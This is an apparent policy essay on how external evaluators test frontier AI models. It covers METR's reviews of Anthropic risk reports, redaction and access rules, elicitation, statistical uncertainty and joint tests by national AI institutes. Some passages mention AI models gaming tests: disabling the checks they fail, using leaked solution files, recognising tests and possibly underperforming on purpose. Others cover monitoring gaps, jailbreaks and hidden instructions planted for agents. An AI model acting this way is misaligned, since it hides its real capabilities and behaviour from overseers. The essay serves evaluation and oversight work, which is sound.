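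Critics think that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn, had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. Korbak knows better than most people what the evaluators asked for, though he may hold a grudge over his dismissal.

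OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, monitoring systems and "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That is much more access than most external evaluators get, but less than an employee has.

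Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing the matter in any depth. Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

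Requiring confirmation is reasonable, since an engineer may be wrong and a false accusation could do real damage. But an engineer who needs the company's involvement before speaking freely may prefer to say nothing, particularly after the dismissals. The forum's one-to-one conversations would work better. The evaluators could still verify the story before publishing it, without telling the company who raised it.

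### What METR learned from withheld examples

METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic is a useful test of whether deeper access changes an evaluator's mind. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have employee-like access because METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced it.

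Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

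A few confidential examples were enough to change the reviewers' view of a major safeguard, and the reviewers didn't need to use the model. A reader of the public report would have formed too favourable an impression of the safeguard. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But evaluators need such examples to judge a monitor, so secrecy about monitoring is likely to make a company look safer than it is.

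The review also shows the limits of this kind of access. Jurkovic and colleagues depended on what Anthropic chose to include in its internal report, and they were not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk. An embedded team could have asked for a random sample of the monitors' records, including cases the company had not thought worth mentioning.

Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback and kept their conclusions the same. A veto can mislead the public even if a company rarely uses it. If evaluators write ten reviews, three of them damning, and companies block two of those three, readers see eight reviews, only one of them damning, and cannot tell that two are missing. A right to redact is safer because the rest of the review still appears.

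In November, METR published a more detailed assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had only a right to redact it. METR had received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

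This time Anthropic used its right, and its redactions limited how precisely METR could report the acceleration. They also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research down, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR acknowledged that the report was missing some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In October METR had seen little, but it could publish everything it wrote. In November it saw much more and had better grounds for its conclusions, but readers have to take more on trust.

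### Does deeper access make evaluators dependent?

An embedded evaluator depends on the company's continuing permission. It works on the company's hardware, gets to know the company's staff and would lose most of its knowledge if the company ended the arrangement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering.

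The evidence from METR is mildly reassuring. METR called Anthropic's report inadequate five days after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, when METR had a lot to lose. In November it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But METR is probably the best-known evaluator, and a company that cut off its access would attract bad publicity. A small, little-known evaluator would have much less protection.

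The risk still seems worth taking for questions about training and internal monitoring, which outsiders can hardly answer any other way. For a hacking test on a released model, an evaluator can often rely on queries and remain outside the company. It would also help if someone other than the company decided whether an embedded evaluator could stay. A regulator could require a minimum period of access, with early termination only for stated causes such as a security breach.

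### Keeping secrets without hiding the findings

Providers have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access to the weights also gives thieves another target to bribe or hack.

Having evaluators work in a secure room guards against theft. They use machines that they cannot copy files from, and take away only notes that someone has checked. The hardware and office space that Anthropic provided to METR could serve a similar purpose. However, the company may be able to watch what the evaluators do, so the Commission's power over logging is valuable.

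Under the Commission's own procedure, a provider facing a proposed fine can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full file, sometimes only at the Commission's premises, but are not allowed to pass its contents to the provider. This protects other companies' secrets while letting the provider defend itself. A similar group of outsiders could check whether a company's redactions to an evaluator's report were justified.

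Tiered reports give different readers different amounts of detail. For a test of a monitor, the public version might give the share of attacks the monitor missed. The AI Office would also get the examples, and only the company would get the exact prompts that worked, to fix the weakness. The company could push everything embarrassing into the confidential versions. The AI Office could guard against this by requesting the full report under Article 91 and comparing it with the public one.

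Marked redactions at least show readers that something is missing. METR already does some of this. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to indicate which conclusions draw on non-public evidence. This helps readers decide how much to trust those conclusions, but they still cannot check them.

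*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, including enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation where feasible. The forum's letter is more specific about the exceptions and would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is the exception most open to abuse, because a company could apply it to almost anything about how it trains a model. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI usefully bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it would be stronger if an outsider settled disputes over the reason for a request.

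The AI Office will discuss many of these issues at an online workshop in January 2027. In its call for participants, published on 27 November, the European Commission asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see. It suggests internal-only models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and how evaluators could widen an assessment once it has begun. Other questions cover when and for how long a provider may delay a report, when it may redact one, and whether the report should show what is missing and how this affects the conclusions.

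The recent agreements suggest that evaluators need more time and broader access. Six days was too short for the Hugging Face investigation, and an evaluator confined to one training run may find a problem whose cause lies in another. A sensible default would let evaluators follow such leads unless the company gives a written reason, which the evaluators could then publish. Publication delays should have a fixed limit, because a finding is of little use once the company has replaced the model.

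The Commission also asks which systemic risks suit embedded evaluation. Loss of control is the clearest case, since much of the evidence is in training records and internal use. Manipulation suits it less because it often depends on how people respond to a model over months, and an evaluator in the company's offices may learn little about that.

Secrecy can also stop an evaluator from proving its competence, because it may have done its best work under a confidentiality agreement. The Commission raises this problem in discussing qualifications. If the AI Office relied only on publications, it would favour evaluators whose clients allowed them to publish. It could instead ask companies to let its staff read the confidential reports, though companies might be more willing to release flattering ones.

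## What makes a test result good evidence

Good access does not guarantee a good test. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten hacking tasks, each a break-in to a simulated company network, and lets it try each task ten times. The model succeeds in 12 of the 100 attempts, and the provider concludes that it would be of little use to criminals. That conclusion holds only if all of these are true:

1. The 12 successes and the 88 failures are genuine.
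2. The model would succeed about as often at other tasks of the same kind.
3. It could not have done much better with different instructions, more computing power or better tools.
4. A real network is about as hard to break into as the simulated one.
5. Criminals who worked with the model would not achieve much more than it achieved alone.

Any of these assumptions could be false. The marking software might reject correct solutions, the ten tasks might be unusually hard, or the model might refuse to hack. Many small firms also have weaker defences than the simulation. Even a model that never completes a break-in might save a skilled criminal weeks of work.

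A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, at least under the test conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the cause may be the tools, the instructions or bad luck rather than the model. The same amount of testing therefore supports a finding of danger better than a finding of safety.

### Four requirements for an evaluation

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American research institute RAND, proposes four requirements for evaluations: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

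An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. Wrong answer keys weakened the internal validity of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST, describes the effect on a study of whether AI agents can tell which tasks they will get right. If the key for a task was wrong, an agent that solved the task and was confident of its answer looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known marking errors, almost every agent appeared better at judging its own performance.

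Flaws in a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of national AI institutes and the EU, warns that models may look up answers online, disable the checks they are failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment.

A model may also have seen the questions during training. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). However, the programme begins with image analysis rather than dangerous abilities.

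A test result has external validity if it is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's tests of Llama 3 as failing this standard. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but anyone can download Llama 3 and cheaply train its safeguards away, so a determined criminal would not use the version Meta tested.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of downloadable models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes for such models, and most met none, though these practices are not an agreed standard.

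A result is reproducible if somebody else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the scores it catalogued lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on the length of the model's output. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Confidential tests of systemic risk may have better records than these public ones, but outsiders cannot check.

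A test is portable if different organisations can run it on their own systems without much extra work. Suppose one of the AI Office's contractors builds a loss-of-control test around its own servers and one company's model, and the office then wants an appointed expert to run it on another company's model. If adapting the software takes six weeks, and nobody can tell whether the changes made the tasks easier, the test is not portable, even if its first result was sound.

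The Code of Practice requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but not portability, which matters little to a provider that tests only its own models. A network needs portability because its members cannot divide up the work or check one another unless they can pass tests to each other. Shared software such as the British institute's Inspect already makes this easier.

The requirements can also conflict. A test on the live internet is realistic but hard to repeat, because websites change. A human uplift study may be the best evidence of how much a model helps novices, but an evaluator has to recruit new participants to repeat it. Paskov and colleagues accept that some evaluations will not be reproducible and ask evaluators to justify this.

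### Why a low score may not mean a safe model

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, more computing power, extra tools or further training. Without it, an evaluator can mistake a model that refuses a task, or lacks the right tools, for one that cannot do it.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 virology questions and answers 24 of the other 40 correctly, for a score of 24%. If the questions it refused were no harder than the rest, it would have scored about 60% without its safeguards, and someone who stole the weights could reach that score by training the refusals away.

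The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and to test it with tools like those it will have in products. Where appropriate, their testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than many external evaluators get.

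The amount of computing power used in a test can greatly affect the result. The international network cites work by the British institute in which models had higher success rates at hacking tasks when given larger budgets. Evaluators can check for this by raising the budget in stages. If the success rate rises from 12% to 20% to 31% as the evaluator doubles the budget twice, and then the money runs out, 31% is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

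Evaluators also differ in how they count attempts. Some treat a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' methods, records that Anthropic reported results this way, using five attempts, in its CBRN evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that succeeds in 12% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five about 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). Both figures are accurate, but a reader who does not know which one the evaluator used could overestimate or underestimate the model's capability by a factor of about four.

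Evaluators can overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting the prompts until the model does well, they may end up with prompts that work only on those tasks. The international network regards this as one of the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

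Sometimes a test result is misleading because of how the evaluator runs the model. Compressing the weights to save memory, or formatting the input wrongly, can worsen the model's performance without any obvious sign. The network addresses this by trying a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores.

No amount of elicitation can prove that a model lacks an ability, because somebody may later find a better method. But the evaluator can report how hard it tried, and a regulator can then compare that effort with what a criminal group or a hostile state could manage.

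### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, such as a fictional company with an implausible name. This makes tests of ability less reliable if the model does badly on purpose, which METR could not rule out for OpenAI's o3. Tests of behaviour become less reliable even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, since training may have taught it to behave well in situations that look like tests.

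The distortion can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. In 100 test scenarios, it misbehaves about twice. The evaluator reports 2%, a fifth of the true rate, even though every scenario ran properly and was marked correctly.

A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the evaluator can't just set aside those 80 scenarios and rely on the other 20. The international network asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that the model puts into words and to discuss how it might affect the result, but accepts that measuring unstated awareness is an unsolved problem.

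Evaluators cannot simply raise their scores to compensate for a model's awareness of being tested, because awareness may also have the opposite effect. A model might write malware if it thinks the request is an exercise, even though it would refuse a real customer. A better approach is to run the same scenario twice, once with a sentence revealing that it is a test. If the model's behaviour changes a lot, the test result is a poor guide to ordinary use. Unchanged behaviour is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised the test both times.

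Records of how the model behaved in real use avoid much of the problem, which is a good argument for embedded evaluation. They are less helpful for rare and catastrophic behaviour, which evaluators need to anticipate before it happens.

### How much a small test can establish

Chance affects the result of even a flawless test. If the 100 attempts in the hacking example were independent, the standard error by the simplest calculation would be √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 6% to 18%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small proportions, gives about 7% to 20%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

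A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty about the model's true success rate. Suppose the model fails 60 times out of 60. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 60 failures are only just enough to make a true rate of 5% look unlikely, and they cannot rule out 3% or 4%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent failures the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 attempts with no successes to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

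A model with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, so even a low rate can help a criminal who keeps trying. Whether this matters depends on the harm. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked and can easily try again, while someone following faulty instructions for a pathogen may lose months on each attempt.

#### Repeated attempts at the same task

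The 100 attempts were not fully independent, because the model tried the same ten tasks ten times each. If it fails a task nine times, it will probably fail the tenth time too. Statisticians describe this with a within-task correlation. At 0, the tasks are all equally hard for the model, so the result of one attempt at a task doesn't help predict the next. At 1, the model either always succeeds or always fails at each task.

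To estimate how many independent attempts a result is worth, the evaluator divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts at each task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 100 attempts then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval around 12% widens from 7–20% to roughly 4–34%. If the provider's own threshold for concern were 20%, the evaluator could not tell from this test whether the model had crossed it.

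More attempts at the same tasks would add little evidence. A hundred attempts at each of the ten tasks would be worth about 20 independent attempts, while a single attempt at each of 100 different tasks would be worth 100. Evaluators therefore have a strong practical reason to pool their tasks, since new hacking or biology tasks are slow and expensive to write.

Pooling would also reduce the burden of careful elicitation. If an evaluator uses 75 of its 100 tasks for elicitation and reserves 25 for the final score, 25 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 11%. The international network points out that the number of tasks in each group matters more than the group's share of the total.

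The correction for repeated attempts is needed only if the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about hacking tasks in general, as a regulator nearly always does. NIST calls a model's accuracy across this wider range of tasks its generalised accuracy. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to separate the effect of question difficulty from other variation. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

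#### Why an average can hide the risk

Two models with the same score can pose different risks. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both score 50%. Given five attempts at each task, the first still solves 50% of them, but the second solves about 97%.

Princeton University's comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which researchers gave each agent the same task five times. Agents often got different results under identical conditions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. This unreliability is a reason for businesses to supervise agents, but it gives regulators little protection against misuse, because a criminal needs only one of the five attempts to work. Evaluators should therefore report the results for each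 task as well as the average.

### What current guidance asks for

Evaluators can now choose from several sets of guidance. RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* in May 2025. The international network agreed on eight broad principles, which UK AISI published in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network followed them with detailed guidance in July. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to report about any evaluation.

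| Guidance | Tests it covers | Distinctive advice |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Benchmarks and human uplift studies, with suggestions for other types | Practices for each stage from design to documentation |
| UK AISI, for the international network | Evaluations in general (February); automated tests (July) | Detailed steps for elicitation; testing across languages and cultures |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Automated benchmarks | Qualified claims; release of transcripts as an emerging practice |
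| Staufer and colleagues | Reports on any type of evaluation | Who the evaluators are, how somebody chose them and who paid |

All four favour explaining the method well enough for others to judge the result. The international network and NIST want evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start and to state how uncertain the result is. Staufer and colleagues want them to justify their choices and set out their assumptions and limitations. Evaluators often neglect these practices, even though they are uncontroversial.

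The network's eight principles do not cover the evaluator's identity, selection or pay, which Staufer and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting a result. The network tells evaluators to keep full logs, while NIST's draft encourages them to release transcripts. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

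Members of the network and the AI industry also left open questions such as how flexible a reporting template should be and whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the ability being tested could lead to harm. A risk model may be unnecessary for an ordinary benchmark, but it is hard to do without one in a test of systemic risk, because nothing else connects the score to the harm.

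The network's July guidance is the most practical of these documents, but it leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for much of what is specific to agents. It also gives no advice on interpreting results, such as how to get from a score of 12% to a conclusion about criminals.

#### What evaluators actually report

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each one 0, 1 or 2 for every item on their list. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluator's access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute scored zero on selection and pay. The only three that scored above zero were by Cohere and Google, about tests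 of their own models.

Practice has improved since then, at least among evaluators that now use the AEF-1 checklist. But the scores are a warning that independent evaluators may be no better than companies at reporting the facts their independence depends on.

### A common minimum for a network

A network could combine these documents into a short list that applies to every type of test. Each report would include:

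- **The claim:** what decision the result is meant to inform, how the ability could lead to harm, and what result would change the evaluator's mind.
- **The model:** the exact version, its settings and tools, and whether its safeguards were on.
- **The elicitation:** what the evaluator tried, how much time and computing power it spent, whether scores were still rising at the end, and whether it kept the final tasks separate.
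- **The numbers:** how many tasks and attempts there were, the result for each task, and an interval that allows for repeated attempts.
- **The checks:** how many transcripts somebody read, and how often the model refused, cheated or wrote that it might be in a test.
- **The evaluator:** who did the work, who chose and paid them, what access they had and what the provider redacted.
- **The limits:** what the result does not establish, and which changes to the model would make it out of date.

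The evaluator would also give the AI Office the code and tasks in a form that another member could run, adding the portability that the Code lacks. The public would get less information, because detailed weapons tasks could help someone build a weapon. Even the Canadian case for transparency, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), makes an exception for sensitive datasets and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

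With this minimum, the finding in the hacking example might read: "With its safeguards off, the model completed 12 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Its success rate on similar tasks is probably between 4% and 34%. Its results were still improving when our computing budget ran out, and in nine attempts the model wrote that it might be in a test. We did not study how much it would help a skilled criminal." A regulator would be much less likely to misuse this than "12%" alone.

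The list would be a burden for small evaluators, which may not have the staff to read hundreds of transcripts. France's national institute, whose views UK AISI also summarises, suggests starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. That is sensible for choosing which risks to study, but a light test with weak elicitation is likely to miss a dangerous ability. A network could reduce the burden by sharing software that fills in the settings and calculates the intervals automatically.

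### Would standards freeze the science?

The main objection to any such minimum is that the field is too young. Elicitation methods change within months, and a benchmark stops being useful once every leading model gets nearly full marks. If the AI Office wrote a particular benchmark into its rules, providers might still have to run it years later. Standards also add work, which could put off new evaluators when there are already too few.

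Paskov and colleagues want standards, but they take this seriously. They propose a taskforce of independent researchers that would publish updated standards regularly, for example every 12 months or after a qualified alert. It would keep a list of systemic risks, with examples of experiments that could detect each one. It would also approve outside evaluators, periodically review their fitness, and audit evaluations by providers, outside evaluators and the AI Office itself.

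The taskforce could be part of the Scientific Panel, or of the Advisory Forum if its members were to include providers. The Commission has instead divided similar work among its contractors, the panel and the AI Office. That is quicker than setting up a new body, but nobody is responsible for coordinating the work.

An annual review seems about right for evaluation methods. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, which would give providers more certainty. Two years is reasonable for the broad duties in the Code but much too long for advice on elicitation.

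The Code partly avoids the problem by requiring "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation without naming a technique, so the requirement rises as the science improves, without any change to the text. But the provider and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is, and the provider will often know more about it. Regular advice from a taskforce, or from the network itself, would give the office something to cite in such disagreements.

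NIST has also moved towards flexibility. Its August 2026 draft gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of a single set of tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a company choosing a product, but a regulator comparing five providers needs common tests more, because otherwise each provider could design an evaluation that its own model passes.

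The sensible compromise is to fix what evaluators must report and leave them fairly free in how they test. Requiring them to state how many attempts they made will not go out of date, as requiring exactly ten might. Evaluators could depart from the recommended methods if they explained why, and members could run a new method alongside an old one for a while to compare scores. The objection is much weaker against a standard of this kind, because an immature science improves through better records of what people tried.

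A serious weakness of a reporting standard is that a complete report can describe a bad test. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thorough the reporting was, so they would give full marks to a report that admitted nobody had reviewed the work and justified the omission. Paskov and colleagues worry that standards could create a false sense of security, and a long, well-organised report is more likely to do that than a short, vague one. The AI Office still needs someone who can tell from the elicitation section when an evaluator made little effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

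## Joint tests by national AI institutes

Even if every evaluator reports its work the same way, somebody has to decide who tests what, and which score to believe when two evaluators disagree. Evaluators who work together have three jobs. They divide the work, so that each risk has someone to write the tasks, run the model and check its answers. They agree on a common method, which covers the version of the model, its instructions, its computing budget and the scoring rules. And they combine the results, explaining any differences and giving the regulator findings it can use.

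A group can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. For example, six evaluators might agree on a method but all test for hacking, leaving nobody to test for manipulation.

### The international network and its exercises

The best public record of evaluators attempting all three jobs comes from a network of national AI institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The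 American member is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

The network has published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models to compare methods and results.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Languages | Who ran the models |
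|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14, in one of the tests | United States, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking | 10 | Singapore and the UK; Australia and Japan reran parts |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models in the main tests | Agents: data leaks and fraud; hacking | 9, for data leaks and fraud | Singapore, the UK, the AI Office and Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |

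The members ran these exercises to learn how to test together, and in February 2025 they warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether any model was fit for release. Anyone could download most of the models, so the institutes did not have to negotiate with a reluctant provider.

### Same model, different scores

Institutes that give one model the same test can get different scores. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a November 2024 pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Llama a well-known set of school maths problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. The American institute recorded 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

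The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about three-fifths of the wrong answers it had first counted came from its own set-up. It would have had little reason to suspect this if it had run the test alone.

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the gap was wider and had a different cause. The British institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the American institute at 82.7. These are F1 scores, which penalise an answer for omissions and additions. The American institute asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two used basic instructions, and only Singapore included examples.

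The network's later guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a way to tell these cases apart. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. By this rule, the maths gap was mostly a mistake, while the reading gap shows that the institutes were measuring slightly different things. If a regulator wanted to know the model's full ability, 82.7 would be the best of the three figures. The average, 77.8, is unlikely to be useful to a regulator.

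The institutes learned from this and, for the hacking tests of February 2025, agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, Britain's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits these changes with faster review. The British institute could then run 800 attempts at one set of hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and 130,000 samples from a test that France had built for its own use.

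### When the marker is also a model

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the other half of the February 2025 exercise, in which Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts in each. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Another model marked the responses, and then people at the institutes checked the marks in languages they knew.

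The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

The automated marker disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 15.0% for Telugu and 18.9% for Japanese, which is more than the difference between the two models' average scores. In Japanese, the choice of marker could therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The marker's most common mistake was to pass a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The marker accepted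 this, but the human reviewer thought the response was helping the user to test the hair.

Human review also has problems, because a common scoring rule does not help much if reviewers apply the laws and customs of different countries. The Canadian team translated prompts for Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the prompts no longer described any misuse.

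### Testing agents

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both halves of the exercise. Singapore led the half on data leaks and fraud, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. A safe agent leaves that tweet out or asks the user about it.

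The larger of the two agents passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Two models served as markers this time, and their judgments differed from the human reviewers' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the marker and the language. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. On some harmless tasks, an agent that could not use its tools failed even though it had done nothing dangerous. On tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, an agent could pass because it was unable to carry out the instruction. The Canadian team thinks this explains why both agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A regulator that saw only the pass rate might mistake an agent's poor Farsi for safe behavior.

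#### Which settings mattered

The British institute led the hacking tests. It worked with the AI Office and Australia to run two downloadable models on two sets of tasks, Intercode and the much harder Cybench, changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | What the institutes changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (the randomness of the model's output) | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Fell at high values for one model, but not the other |
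| Computing budget | Doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) | Almost none |
| Instructions | Added guidance on how to reason | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removed one of the two main tools | No significant effect overall |

The choice of tasks affected scores far more than any of these settings. With the standard settings, the models succeeded in 57% and 68% of attempts on Intercode but about 8% and 11% on Cybench. If a network fixed every setting but let each member choose its own hacking tasks, the members' scores would still not be comparable.

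A larger token budget had no effect in these tests, but it might with more capable models. One of the two models often used up its budget by repeating itself, and a stronger one might use the extra tokens to solve more tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few tasks before each full test, which is more useful than copying the settings they used. They also found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

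Faulty tasks caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required an online file that the test environment apparently couldn't reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of faults in the environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though a better model could probably have worked around many of them.

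Someone has to read the transcripts to find a wrong file name in a test task. Repeating the test at a second institute would not reveal the error, because both institutes would use the same faulty task and agree on the result.

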